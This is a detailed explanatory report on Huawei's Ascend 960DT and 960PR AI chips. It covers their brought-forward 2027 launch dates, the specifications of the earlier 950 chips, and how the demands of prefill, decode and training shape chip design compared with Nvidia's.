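# Huawei's Ascend 960DT and 960PR AI chips: launch dates, designs and comparison with Nvidia

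## How AI chips are measured and what prefill, decode and training demand of them

On 17 September 2026 Huawei announced new launch dates for its next AI chips, both earlier than it had planned. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the Ascend 960PR in the third, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips As it Targets Nvidia* (2026). DT stands for decode and training, and PR for prefill and recommendation, the work Huawei intends each chip to do, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews in *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). These workloads strain different parts of a chip, which is the argument for building two chips instead of one.

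### Four figures and a number format

Huawei calls its AI chips NPUs (neural processing units), while Nvidia calls its equivalents GPUs. Both mostly multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications", each built from ordinary multiplications and additions.

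Arithmetic speed is how many of those multiplications and additions the chip can do in a second. The usual unit is the PFLOPS, 10^15 operations a second; an EFLOPS is a thousand times more. Memory capacity, in gigabytes, determines how much of a model and its working data fits on the chip. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read that memory, usually in terabytes a second. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast it can exchange data with other chips, which matters because the largest models do not fit on one. All four figures are upper limits, and real programs run below them.

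Memory accounts for much of the cost of high-end AI chips. Most of these chips use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. In *HBM Is Not All You Need*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) put HBM's share of manufacturing cost at 18% for Nvidia's A100 and 45% for the B200, two generations later. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, the Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) note that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

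A chip's arithmetic speed means little unless the number format is also given. A model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set by training that a chip can store with more or fewer bits. FP8 uses 8 bits, enough for 256 patterns, and FP4 uses 4 bits, enough for 16. Having so few values makes rounding coarse, though 4-bit formats recover some of the lost precision by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale. Each halving of the bits halves the memory a model occupies and the bytes the chip has to move. It also typically at least doubles the peak speed, because circuits for shorter numbers are smaller.

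Chips differ in which formats they run fastest. Wei and colleagues note that the native low-precision format of Nvidia's chips moved from 16 bits on the A100 to FP8 on the H100 and a 4-bit format on the B200. Comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP8 speed therefore favors the first.

Sparsity can also inflate a headline figure. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip half of the multiplications if two weights in every group of four are zero, which doubles the peak speed on paper. Most models in service do not have weights arranged like that, so the fair figure for comparison is the dense one, which assumes that the chip skips nothing. The two are easy to mix up. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026), for example, gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOPS (1.979 PFLOPS), which is the sparse figure; the dense one is about 989 TFLOPS.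 ServerNews does not label Huawei's announced speeds for the 960DT and 960PR as either dense or sparse.

### Arithmetic or memory: which takes longer

To run any piece of a model, a chip must fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them. Modern chips overlap the two, so the slower one sets the pace. imec's *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute, accordingly takes the longer of the two times as an idealised estimate of the whole:

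time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

This is a lower bound. A chip that could not overlap the two at all would take the sum of their times, which is at most twice the longer one.

Whether arithmetic or memory limits a job's speed depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, calls a chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth its "machine balance". A job with an intensity above the balance is compute-bound, meaning that faster arithmetic would speed it up and faster memory would not. Below the balance, a job is memory-bound and the reverse is true. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 dense TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, so its balance is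 about 295 operations per byte. A job with a lower intensity leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

### Prefill and decode

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they answer a request in two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the rest one at a time, since each new token depends on those before it. Both stages store intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache so that the model does not have to recompute them. The cache grows in proportion to the combined length of the prompt and answer.

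For example, a model with 40 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each has 20 GB of weights. This model uses all its parameters for every token, unlike "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of them. The prompt is 100,000 tokens long, about the length of a novel. Prefill requires about 2 operations per parameter for each token, roughly one multiplication and one addition, excluding attention (the step that combines information from different tokens).

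| Step | Operations | Weights read | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of the whole prompt | 8 × 10^15 | 20 GB | 400,000 |
| Decode of one token for one user | 8 × 10^10 | 20 GB | 4 |
| Decode of one token each for 100 users together | 8 × 10^12 | 20 GB | 400 |

The first row assumes that the chip reads the weights once for the entire prompt. Serving software often splits a long prompt into pieces, and the chip then reads the weights again for each piece. Even with pieces of 1,000 tokens, the intensity would be 4,000, far above the H100's balance.

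The example leaves out attention, which adds substantial work at this length. Attention work in prefill grows with the square of the prompt length (*When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, 2026), while the rest grows in proportion to the length. A conventional model of this size might have 48 layers with an internal width of 8,192. On 100,000 tokens, its attention would need about another 8 × 10^15 operations, doubling the total. Newer designs reduce this work by varying amounts. The example is therefore useful for comparing chips but is a poor guide to how long a user would wait.

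Measurements on real hardware match these calculations. Wei and colleagues ran prefill on a single A100 for four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the chip reached over 70% of its peak arithmetic speed. About 97% of its memory bandwidth went unused at 4,000 tokens, and more than 99% at 16,000. Arithmetic speed becomes the limit on shorter prompts too. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* puts the threshold at about 256 tokens on an H100, while Wei and colleagues put it at about 1,000. An operator who runs prefill on a chip with expensive memory is therefore paying for bandwidth that prefill barely uses.

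Decode, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth. For each new token, the chip rereads all the weights and the KV cache but does little computation on them, about 1 operation per byte with 16-bit weights. At that rate, an H100 reading memory at full speed would do roughly 3.35 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of its dense peak.

Batching improves on this because one reading of the weights can serve many users. One request can keep a prefill chip busy, while a decode chip needs tens to hundreds of requests together to make full use of its memory bandwidth, according to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a paper on serving many variants of a model. But each user has a separate KV cache, which takes up memory and which the chip must read for every token. Wei and colleagues give the cache of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as about 2 GB for 8,000 tokens in a 16-bit format. At that rate, one user's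 100,000-token prompt would need about 25 GB, more than all the weights of the example model. Memory capacity therefore limits batch size, which largely determines how efficiently a decode chip runs.

More arithmetic would help decode very little. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, simulated BLOOM, a model of 176 billion parameters, spread over eight chips. Large arithmetic units brought only marginal gains in decode, so the proposed decode chip has small ones and keeps its HBM. Larger on-chip caches did not help much either, because decode reuses little of the weand KV cache data it reads. Ma and Patterson reach a similar view from recent model trends that make decode harder, including mixtures of experts, long prompts and "reasoning" models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. Each of these strains memory capacity and bandwidth. The only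 trend they list that calls for more arithmetic is diffusion, which generates all tokens together.

Ma and Patterson caution that when several chips share a model in decode, they exchange small, frequent messages, and the delay before each message arrives can matter more than the interconnect bandwidth. High interconnect bandwidth on a specification sheet is therefore weaker evidence of fast decode than high memory bandwidth.

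### Training and recommendation

Training resembles prefill in its arithmetic, a comparison Ma and Patterson also make, because the chip processes all the tokens of a text together. In training, the chip then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which brings the total to about 6 operations per parameter per token instead of 2. Huawei has put training on the same chip as decode, despite its similarity to prefill.

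Memory and communication are the likely reasons. Running a model requires memory for the weights and the KV cache. Training also requires memory for the gradients (the corrections computed at each step), running averages of them, and a more precise copy of the weights. A common recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 640 GB for the 40-billion-parameter example that takes 20 GB to serve. The work has to be spread over many chips, which must combine their gradients at each step before starting the next. In a September 2026 press release, which the Chinese trade site e-works carried as *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*, Huawei says this communication takes up more than 40% of training time in very large clusters of conventional servers. The problem is well known, but the figure deserves some caution because Huawei sells an alternative to such clusters.

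Training can therefore use all of a chip's resources. A chip with large, fast memory suits both decode and training, although decode would leave much of its arithmetic capacity idle and training would benefit from more.

Recommendation systems choose which products, videos or posts to show a user. Many newer ones run a user's history through a model in one pass and score the candidates, much as prefill processes a prompt, and they produce little or no text afterwards. Huawei's pairing of recommendation with prefill makes most sense for these systems. Older ones spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, which strains memory.

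### Why operators separate prefill from decode

Until recently, most operators ran both stages on the same chips, mixing the prefill of new requests with the decode of those already under way. A long prompt can then delay the answers to other requests. *DualScale* (2026), a study of energy use in serving, describes spikes in the delay between one token and the next. Disaggregated serving addresses this by using one pool of chips for prefill and another for decode, with the KV cache sent between them. The operator can also size each pool separately. According to *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026), DistServe, an early disaggregated system, handled substantially more requests within its time limits than systems that kept the stages together.

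DistServe achieved its gains with ordinary GPUs in both pools, but an operator who separates the stages can buy a different chip for each. Wei and colleagues tried this on real hardware, running prefill on four cards from the chip company Tenstorrent and decode on one A100. The Tenstorrent cards cost about $1,300 each and use graphics memory, which is cheaper than HBM. For comparison, they split the stages across two A100s and also tried an idealised scheme in which both kinds of hardware handled both stages.

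On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the mixed system served 3.2 times as many requests on time as the better of the two alternatives. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it served 1.85 times as many as the pair of A100s but only 1.1 times as many as the idealised scheme, so much of the gain over the A100s came from adding low-cost computing power, not from the split. Specialised prefill hardware helps when prompts are long, but on the smallest model, with prompts of only 512 tokens, the mixed system served 24 requests a second against 45.6 for the two A100s.

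In the same experiment, Wei and colleagues ran prefill mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, with some 4-bit weights, and kept decode at 16 bits because rounding errors build up over a long answer. They found no measurable loss of quality. This result gives some support for putting the fastest low-precision arithmetic on the prefill chip, but it doesn't show that prefill entirely in 4 bits would work as well.

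When prefill and decode run on separate chips, the prompt's cache has to move between them. Wei and colleagues estimate that moving the 2 GB cache of an 8,000-token prompt over a 100-gigabit network takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, or 10–15% of the prefill time. Their system hides most of this delay by sending each layer's share of the cache while the chip is still computing later layers. With a 100,000-token prompt the transfer is about twelve times larger, and interconnect bandwidth starts to matter for serving as well as for training.

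The balance between the pools is harder to get right because demand shifts between long prompts with short answers and short prompts with long answers. *DualScale* notes that even with identical chips, reconfiguring part of a pool means reloading the model and letting current requests finish. With specialised chips, the operator settles much of the ratio at purchase, because a prefill chip can still decode but its slower memory makes it a poor substitute for a decode chip.

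## The 2025 roadmap and the Ascend 950 chips that followed it

Huawei launched its first Ascend chip, the 310, in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the 910 on what was then one of its most advanced processes, according to the analysis firm TechInsights. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American companies from selling to listed firms without a licence. In 2020 the government extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Huawei turned to SMIC, the largest chipmaker in mainland China, whose processes were less advanced.

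The 910B and the 910C followed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that the 910B improved on the 910's arithmetic speed by less than it appears, though its memory was faster and could be twice as large. CSET thinks Huawei meant the 910C to double the 910B's performance but cut its specifications back to the 910B's level, possibly because of manufacturing problems. *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, from Tom's Hardware, contradicts this, putting the 910C at up to 800 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, with 128 GB of memory at 3.2 TB/s. Huawei's claim of 300 PFLOPS for a machine with 384 of the chips, or about 780 TFLOPS each, supports the higher figure.

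### The roadmap of September 2025

On 18 September 2025 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced four chips for the next three years at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. In his speech, published as *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), he expected mainland China's chip manufacturing processes to lag "for a relatively long time". Huawei planned to make up for this by linking thousands of chips into one machine. It would also release a new generation about once a year and double the arithmetic speed each time.

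| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960 | Ascend 970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Q1 2026 | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 | Q4 2028 |
| FP8 speed | 1 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
| FP4 speed | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 14.4 TB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

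The dates, the arithmetic speeds and the 950DT's memory figures come from Xu's speech. He gave no memory figures for the 950PR and gave some of the 960's and 970's specifications as multiples of those of earlier chips. *Huawei Connect 2025*, a summary by the research firm Forrester, supplies the missing figures. The speech also confirms two of Forrester's numbers. Xu announced a machine with 15,488 Ascend 960s, 4,460 TB of memory and 34 PB/s (34,000 TB/s) of interconnect bandwidth, or 288 GB and 2.2 TB/s per chip.

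The 960's memory bandwidth is less clear. Xu said it would be twice that of the 950 chips, which means 8 TB/s if he meant the 950DT and 3.2 TB/s if he meant the 950PR. Forrester's figure is 9.6 TB/s. Xu also said the 960 would have twice as many interconnect ports, but its interconnect bandwidth was to rise by only a tenth.

The two 950 chips share one processor design but use different memory, both kinds developed by Huawei. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, which Xu presented as a low-cost form of HBM, and the 950DT uses the faster HiZQ 2.0. Based on the announced figures, the 950PR's machine balance is 625 FP8 operations per byte of memory traffic, compared with 250 for the 950DT. The two chips should therefore be about equally fast at prefill, while the 950DT should be up to 2.5 times as fast at decode.

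Xu announced no such split for the 960. Its ratio of compute to memory bandwidth would have been about 208 operations per byte, close to the 950DT's, so a customer who wanted it only for prefill would still have paid for fast memory.

The 950 generation also added support for the number formats FP8, HiF8 (Huawei's own 8-bit format) and MXFP4 (an open 4-bit format). The earlier 910C has no native FP8 or FP4 arithmetic. Huawei planned to introduce its own 4-bit format, HiF4, with the 960.

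Huawei also changed the vector units, which do the work other than matrix multiplication. They can now run many small threads that each follow their own path through the data, as Nvidia's GPUs do, and the smallest block of memory they can fetch has shrunk from 512 bytes to 128. Both changes help with data scattered across memory, such as the large lookup tables of older recommendation systems.

*CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a paper on automatically generating code for Ascend chips, reports that the 950 keeps the basic matrix operations of the 910B but differs in its vector units. Programmers moving from the older chips should therefore be able to reuse some of their knowledge, though the vector code needs new work. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, describes the new chips as having an all-new instruction set.

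### The 950PR and the Atlas 350 card

Huawei met the first date on the roadmap when it began selling the Atlas 350, a plug-in server card with one 950PR, on 20 March 2026. The card's memory was smaller and slower than Xu had announced for the chip. The market researcher TrendForce reported 112 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s and a power consumption of 600 W. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* compared the memory figures with the 950PR's 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s.

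The Atlas 350 has less memory and bandwidth than Huawei announced for the 950PR because it uses the smaller of the chip's two versions. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a reference page on the Ascend family, reproduces the specifications from Huawei's technical white paper on the 950. The larger version has 32 matrix cores and the announced 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. The version in the Atlas 350 has 28 cores, 112 GB and 1.4 TB/s, each one-eighth lower.

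Chipmakers often sell one design in several grades, because manufacturing defects leave some cores unusable or because running fewer cores saves power. The full 950 design has 36 matrix cores, and even the better version of the 950PR uses only 32 of them. That version's FP4 speed is 1.784 PFLOPS, 11% below the roadmap's 2 PFLOPS. The Atlas 350 reaches 1.561 PFLOPS, 22% below the roadmap figure.

By contrast, the card itself limits interconnect bandwidth. The 950 design supports about 2 TB/s, and Tom's Hardware repeats that figure in its account of the Atlas 350. Lockwood's page gives 424 GB/s per card when two are linked directly and 318 GB/s when four are, which is at best about a fifth of the chip's capacity. This may not matter for prefill on single cards, but it makes the cards poorly suited to a model spread over many chips.

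Huawei claimed that the Atlas 350 has about 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market to comply with US rules. This probably refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which the Atlas 350's 425 TFLOPS are 2.87 times the H20's 148. But the H20's memory bandwidth is 4 TB/s, nearly three times the Atlas 350's. The Atlas 350 should therefore be clearly faster than the H20 in prefill but slower in decode.

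TrendForce also relays a claim that the 950PR generates images and other media up to 60% faster than the H20. If that figure is right, the 950PR's advantage in media generation is much smaller than its advantage in peak speed.

### The 950DT in Huawei's product listings

The 950DT comes in more versions. According to Lockwood, the white paper lists it with 36, 32 or 28 matrix cores and with either 144 or 96 GB of memory, always at 4 TB/s. The best version meets the roadmap in full, with 1.034 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2.007 in FP4.

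These totals include the output of both the vector units and the matrix units. The matrix units alone contribute about 0.97 PFLOPS in FP8 and 1.95 in FP4, based on the published speeds in different formats. The difference is small, but it matters in close comparisons with Nvidia, whose headline figures count only the matrix units.

Two of Huawei's products use lesser versions. Huawei lists each cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the large machine for which Xu announced the chip, with 64 chips and 96 GB of memory per chip. The cabinet's listed FP4 speed is 114.1 PFLOPS, or 1.78 per chip, which matches the 32-core version. The Atlas 650E, an air-cooled server, has eight 950DTs, again with 96 GB each. Huawei gives its total FP4 speed as 12.48 PFLOPS, or 1.56 per chip, which matches the 28-core version.

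| | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, roadmap | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 950PR, 32 cores | 0.92 PFLOPS | 1.78 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 950PR in the Atlas 350 | 0.80 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | up to 0.42 TB/s |
| 950DT, roadmap | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
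| 950DT, best version | 1.03 PFLOPS | 2.01 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 0.92 PFLOPS | 1.78 PFLOPS | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |
| 950DT in the Atlas 650E | 0.80 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | up to 1.68 TB/s |

For decode, the loss of memory matters more than the loss of arithmetic speed. If a model has 20 GB of weights and each user needs 2 GB for their KV cache, roughly what 8,000 tokens require on a mid-sized model, a 144 GB chip has room for 62 users and a 96 GB chip for 38. One-third less memory means almost 40% fewer users because the weights take up the same space on both chips. The 96 GB chip can still read its memory just as fast, so users need not wait longer for their answers.

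The 960's planned 288 GB of memory was twice the 144 GB that Xu announced for the 950DT but three times the 96 GB in these two products, so how large the advance appears also depends on the baseline.

### When customers could get the 950DT

In April 2026, Huawei was still showing the dates from its 2025 roadmap. Its *AI Full Stack Redefined* (2026), a set of slides on the website of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, lists the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026 and a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. In June, WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported that Huawei's cloud business would offer the 950DT in August, suggesting that the chip might arrive early. Li's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (2026) then reported that Huawei planned to show the Atlas 950 SuperPoD publicly for the first time at a Shanghai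 conference in July.

Commercial cloud service instead began on 30 September in China and 30 November in the rest of the world, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) had given the same dates in advance. Huawei may have run a trial for selected customers in August, but a commercial launch that month does not fit these dates.

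TechNode does not specify whether the "Ascend 950" it mentions is the PR or the DT. But the 1,024-card system it describes, with 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and 256 TB of shared memory, matches Huawei's listing for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which uses the 950DT. If the cloud service runs on that machine, the 950DT reached paying customers one day before the quarter Xu had promised, but at least a month after the August date.

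A chip launches when a company first offers or deploys it, even if customers can only rent it from the maker, while volume supply begins when customers can get it in large numbers. According to the Huawei press release *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), Xu told foreign journalists on 17 September 2026 that the volume on the market was "not very big" six months after the 950PR's launch. He said SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still "under testing" and large-scale supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

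At the same conference, Huawei said that Ascend 950 "supernodes", another translation of its term for SuperPoDs, had entered commercial use. The statements are compatible if a few systems were already working for customers while Huawei tested the large ones. Alternatively, the supernodes in use may have contained the 950PR, which Xu had promised in 2025 for SuperPoD servers as well as cards. Neither explanation suggests that customers could order large 950DT machines in quantity that September.

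In mid-November a computing center with 950DTs began operating in a coastal city in southern China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Huawei built it with several other Chinese companies to serve customers abroad.

ServerNews calls it the first cluster built on the 950DT, which seems to conflict with the launch of a 950DT cloud service six weeks earlier. Perhaps it was the first outside Huawei's own cloud or, as in the headline, the first for export. If it was the first of any kind, the cloud service must have started on other chips, and the 950DT arrived in the middle of its promised quarter. Huawei met the roadmap date either way. In early December, it was still unclear whether Huawei would meet Xu's date for large-scale supply.

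### Performance so far

Most of the performance claims for the 950 chips come from Huawei. Xu told the journalists that results of training tests on the 950DT were "pretty good" but gave no numbers. Huawei's cloud business says its system can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes.

It also claims a gain over the previous generation in inference (running trained models). Wallstreetcn's *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用* (2026) puts the gain at 20% or more, while TechNode gives 20% and attributes it to better scheduling, caching and algorithms. Neither report gives the model, the prompt length or the number of chips, so the figure is of little use for comparing the hardware.

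It is nevertheless close to what Xu had projected. In 2025 he said that a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD of 8,192 chips would deliver 26.5 times the inference performance of its predecessor, which had 384 of the older 910C chips. The new machine was to have 21.3 times as many chips, so the gain per chip would be only about 24%, even with FP4. He projected a 17-fold gain in training performance, which is about 20% less per chip than the 910C.

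The published speeds help explain this. In 16-bit arithmetic, the best 950DT reaches 547 TFLOPS, well below the 800 that Tom's Hardware gives for the 910C. The 950 generation gains its speed mainly from shorter number formats, so work that needs 16 bits may not run faster on it. Machines with more chips also tend to lose more time to communication, which would further lower the projected result per chip.

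*CANNBot-CAKE* describes working methods for generating and checking code for the 950. This evidence from outside Huawei's marketing shows that researchers can program the chip, but it reveals little about how the chip performs on a full model. Analysts have often had to start from the announced figures. The research group Epoch AI, for example, lists the 950PR at 2 PFLOPS in FP4 with 128 GB of memory. Neither version in the white paper reaches that speed, and the figure is 28% too high for the Atlas 350.

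### How to read a Huawei date and a Huawei specification

Judging by the 950 chips, the quarter given on Huawei's roadmap is a fairly reliable guide to when the first product will appear. The 950PR arrived eleven days before the end of its quarter, and the 950DT arrived either just before or during its own. But two chips are a small sample, and the August date for the 950DT is a reason for caution about dates earlier than the roadmap's.

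Roadmap dates are a poor guide to when a large customer can equip a data center. Supply of the 950PR was still small after six months. Xu's forecast for the 950DT implies a wait of roughly three months or more after the cloud launch. A company planning around a new Ascend chip should allow at least one or two quarters between launch and volume supply, and longer if production falls short.

Huawei's announced specifications have described the best version of a chip, and the 950PR's announced arithmetic speed was slightly higher than even its best version reached. The chips in actual products were 11–22% slower at FP4 than announced and had less memory, by an eighth in the Atlas 350 and by a third in the two 950DT systems. Memory bandwidth was closer to the announced figures, and the 950DT kept its full 4 TB/s in both systems. For any later Ascend chip, the specifications of the server or card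 on sale are a safer basis for comparison than those from the launch speech.

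## September 2026: which launch dates moved, and by how much

Huawei announced earlier dates for both chips on 17 September 2026, in a keynote by David Wang, its deputy chairman and rotating chairman, at its annual conference in Shanghai. According to Huawei's Chinese account of the speech, carried by e-works, the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the original plan, and the 960PR will follow in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. Huawei said both dates moved because development of the Ascend 960 had gone faster than it expected.

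Most of the speech was about the demand for computing power and the large machines Huawei is building to meet it. Wang said that the largest models were approaching 10 trillion parameters and would exceed 100 trillion by 2030. He estimated China's inference at about 500 trillion tokens a day and expected it to reach about a million trillion by 2030, roughly a 2,000-fold rise.

He also said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 SuperPoDs to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei's account also gives a figure of more than 1,000 for machines with the 910C alone, so most SuperPoDs in service probably still use that older chip.

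### Counting back from the fourth quarter of 2027

Huawei's September 2025 roadmap had one Ascend 960, due in the fourth quarter of 2027. Converge Digest and dig.watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* both reported that date at the time. Three quarters earlier is the first quarter of 2027 and one quarter earlier is the third, so Huawei's dates match its description of the changes.

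| Chip | Plan in September 2025 | Plan in September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027, as the single Ascend 960 | Q1 2027 | three quarters earlier |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027, as the single Ascend 960 | Q3 2027 | one quarter earlier |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | no quarter given |
| Ascend 980 | not on the roadmap | 2029 | new |

News reports disagree about how far the launch dates moved. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) gives the change as nine months for the 960DT and three for the 960PR (misprinted as "960R"). Some accounts, citing TechCrunch, say the 960DT had been due in the third quarter of 2027 and moved up by about half a year. That original date is wrong. Huawei now expects the 960PR in that quarter, so the mistake may come from mixing up the two chips.

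The 960DT's planned launch is now three quarters earlier, or nominally nine months, but the actual gain could be anything from about six months to about twelve. A launch planned for the fourth quarter could have come on any day from 1 October to 31 December, and one planned for the first quarter can come on any day from 1 January to 31 March. The gain for the 960PR could likewise be anything from almost nothing to about six months.

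Some headlines made the change look larger than it was. Thompson (2026), in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*, writes that the 960DT could arrive "as early as January". Huawei named only the quarter, which begins in January. The 950PR went on sale eleven days before the end of its quarter, and similar timing would put the 960DT's launch in late March.

According to the headline of *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026), the chips moved up "by several quarters", but this is true only of the 960DT. The 960DT is due in early 2027 and the 960PR about half a year later. An operator who wants to run prefill on the 960PR and decode on the 960DT therefore can't do so before the third quarter of 2027, even if Huawei meets both dates.

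The dates appear unchanged since September. On 6 December 2026, *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980* (Violante, 2026) still gave the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and 2029 for the 980. Violante presents the plans as rumours of doubtful reliability, but Wang had announced both dates publicly.

### A chip brought forward and a chip added

The 960DT is essentially the Ascend 960 from the 2025 roadmap under a new name. ServerNews reports the same arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth for it as were planned for the Ascend 960. Huawei has therefore moved up the launch without lowering the announced specifications, which fits its explanation that development went well.

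The 960PR has less memory and much lower memory bandwidth than the 960 that Huawei described in 2025, but twice its FP4 speed. The 2025 roadmap did not include such a chip, so calling the 960PR "one quarter early" means comparing its date with that of a different design. Huawei called the 960 a "series" in 2025 and may already have had a second version in mind, but it did not publish a separate date for one.

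Huawei has also reversed the release order, with the DT chip now coming first. In the 950 generation, the PR chip came first and the DT chip followed about half a year later. The 960PR's faster 4-bit arithmetic may require new circuits, in which case splitting the 960 in two would let Huawei release the nearly finished DT chip without waiting for the PR chip. This is a guess from the reported specifications, as Huawei has not explained the change.

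Huawei also has not said which part of development ran ahead. A chip can be early because the design team finished sooner, the first samples needed no major corrections, or the factory reached an acceptable share of working chips faster than expected. Only the last would suggest that Huawei can also mass-produce the chip sooner. Wang's remark was about research and development, so it is weak evidence about production.

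### What Huawei means by "ready"

Huawei's Chinese account uses the word 就绪, meaning "ready", for both dates. English-language reports called this a "launch" (AsiaOne) or a "release" (Cooter), and ServerNews expects the 960PR's "announcement" in the third quarter. To a buyer, "ready" could mean that Huawei has samples for selected customers to test, that the first machine has begun work in a data center, or that anyone can place an order.

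The closest thing to a statement about sales is in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), published on the morning of the keynote. The newspaper expected the 960 chips to be "commercially available in 2027", which could mean any time that year and so also fits the old date.

The 950DT's timing suggests that "ready" means something less than general sale for the 960DT. Xu forecast that large-scale supply of the 950DT may begin only in early 2027, when the 960DT is also due. If the 960DT went on general sale then, customers would have good reason to cancel or delay their 950DT orders, because the newer chip has twice the arithmetic speed and memory. Samples or a first deployment in the first quarter, with larger numbers later in 2027, would fit Xu's forecast better.

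Deploying first in Huawei's own cloud would also follow the precedent of the 950DT, which customers could apparently rent before they could buy it in quantity. Huawei could then meet its launch date with a small number of chips.

### Where the specifications come from

In Huawei's account of the keynote, the passage on the chips gives their dates but no speed, memory size or bandwidth for either. The AsiaOne report also has no chip specifications, and it says Wang did not specify how many chips a single SuperPoD could connect, although Huawei's account gives 4,096 for the new machine. Reports that Huawei disclosed no specifications may therefore reflect what Wang said on stage, while other material from the conference contained more.

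ServerNews credits the individual figures to *The Register*, a British technology news site, and the accompanying image to another site, Wccftech. The figures cover four chips and include nine number formats for the 960DT. This level of detail suggests a roadmap slide shown at the conference, though ServerNews does not identify one. It attributes the 960DT's memory type to unnamed online sources, so that detail is less well supported than the rest.

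Huawei describes a SuperPoD of 4,096 Ascend 960s with up to 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and up to 1 PB (1,000 TB) of HBM, which is at most about 1.95 PFLOPS and 244 GB per chip. This is a partial check on the figures from ServerNews, which reports 2 PFLOPS in FP8 for both chips, with 288 GB of memory for the 960DT and 192 GB for the 960PR.

The speeds agree after rounding, but the memory matches less closely. With 4,096 chips, the total would be 1.18 PB for the 960DT (288 GB each) and 0.79 PB for the 960PR (192 GB each). Huawei's "1 PB" is probably the 960DT total rounded down, since the 960PR total falls well short of it.

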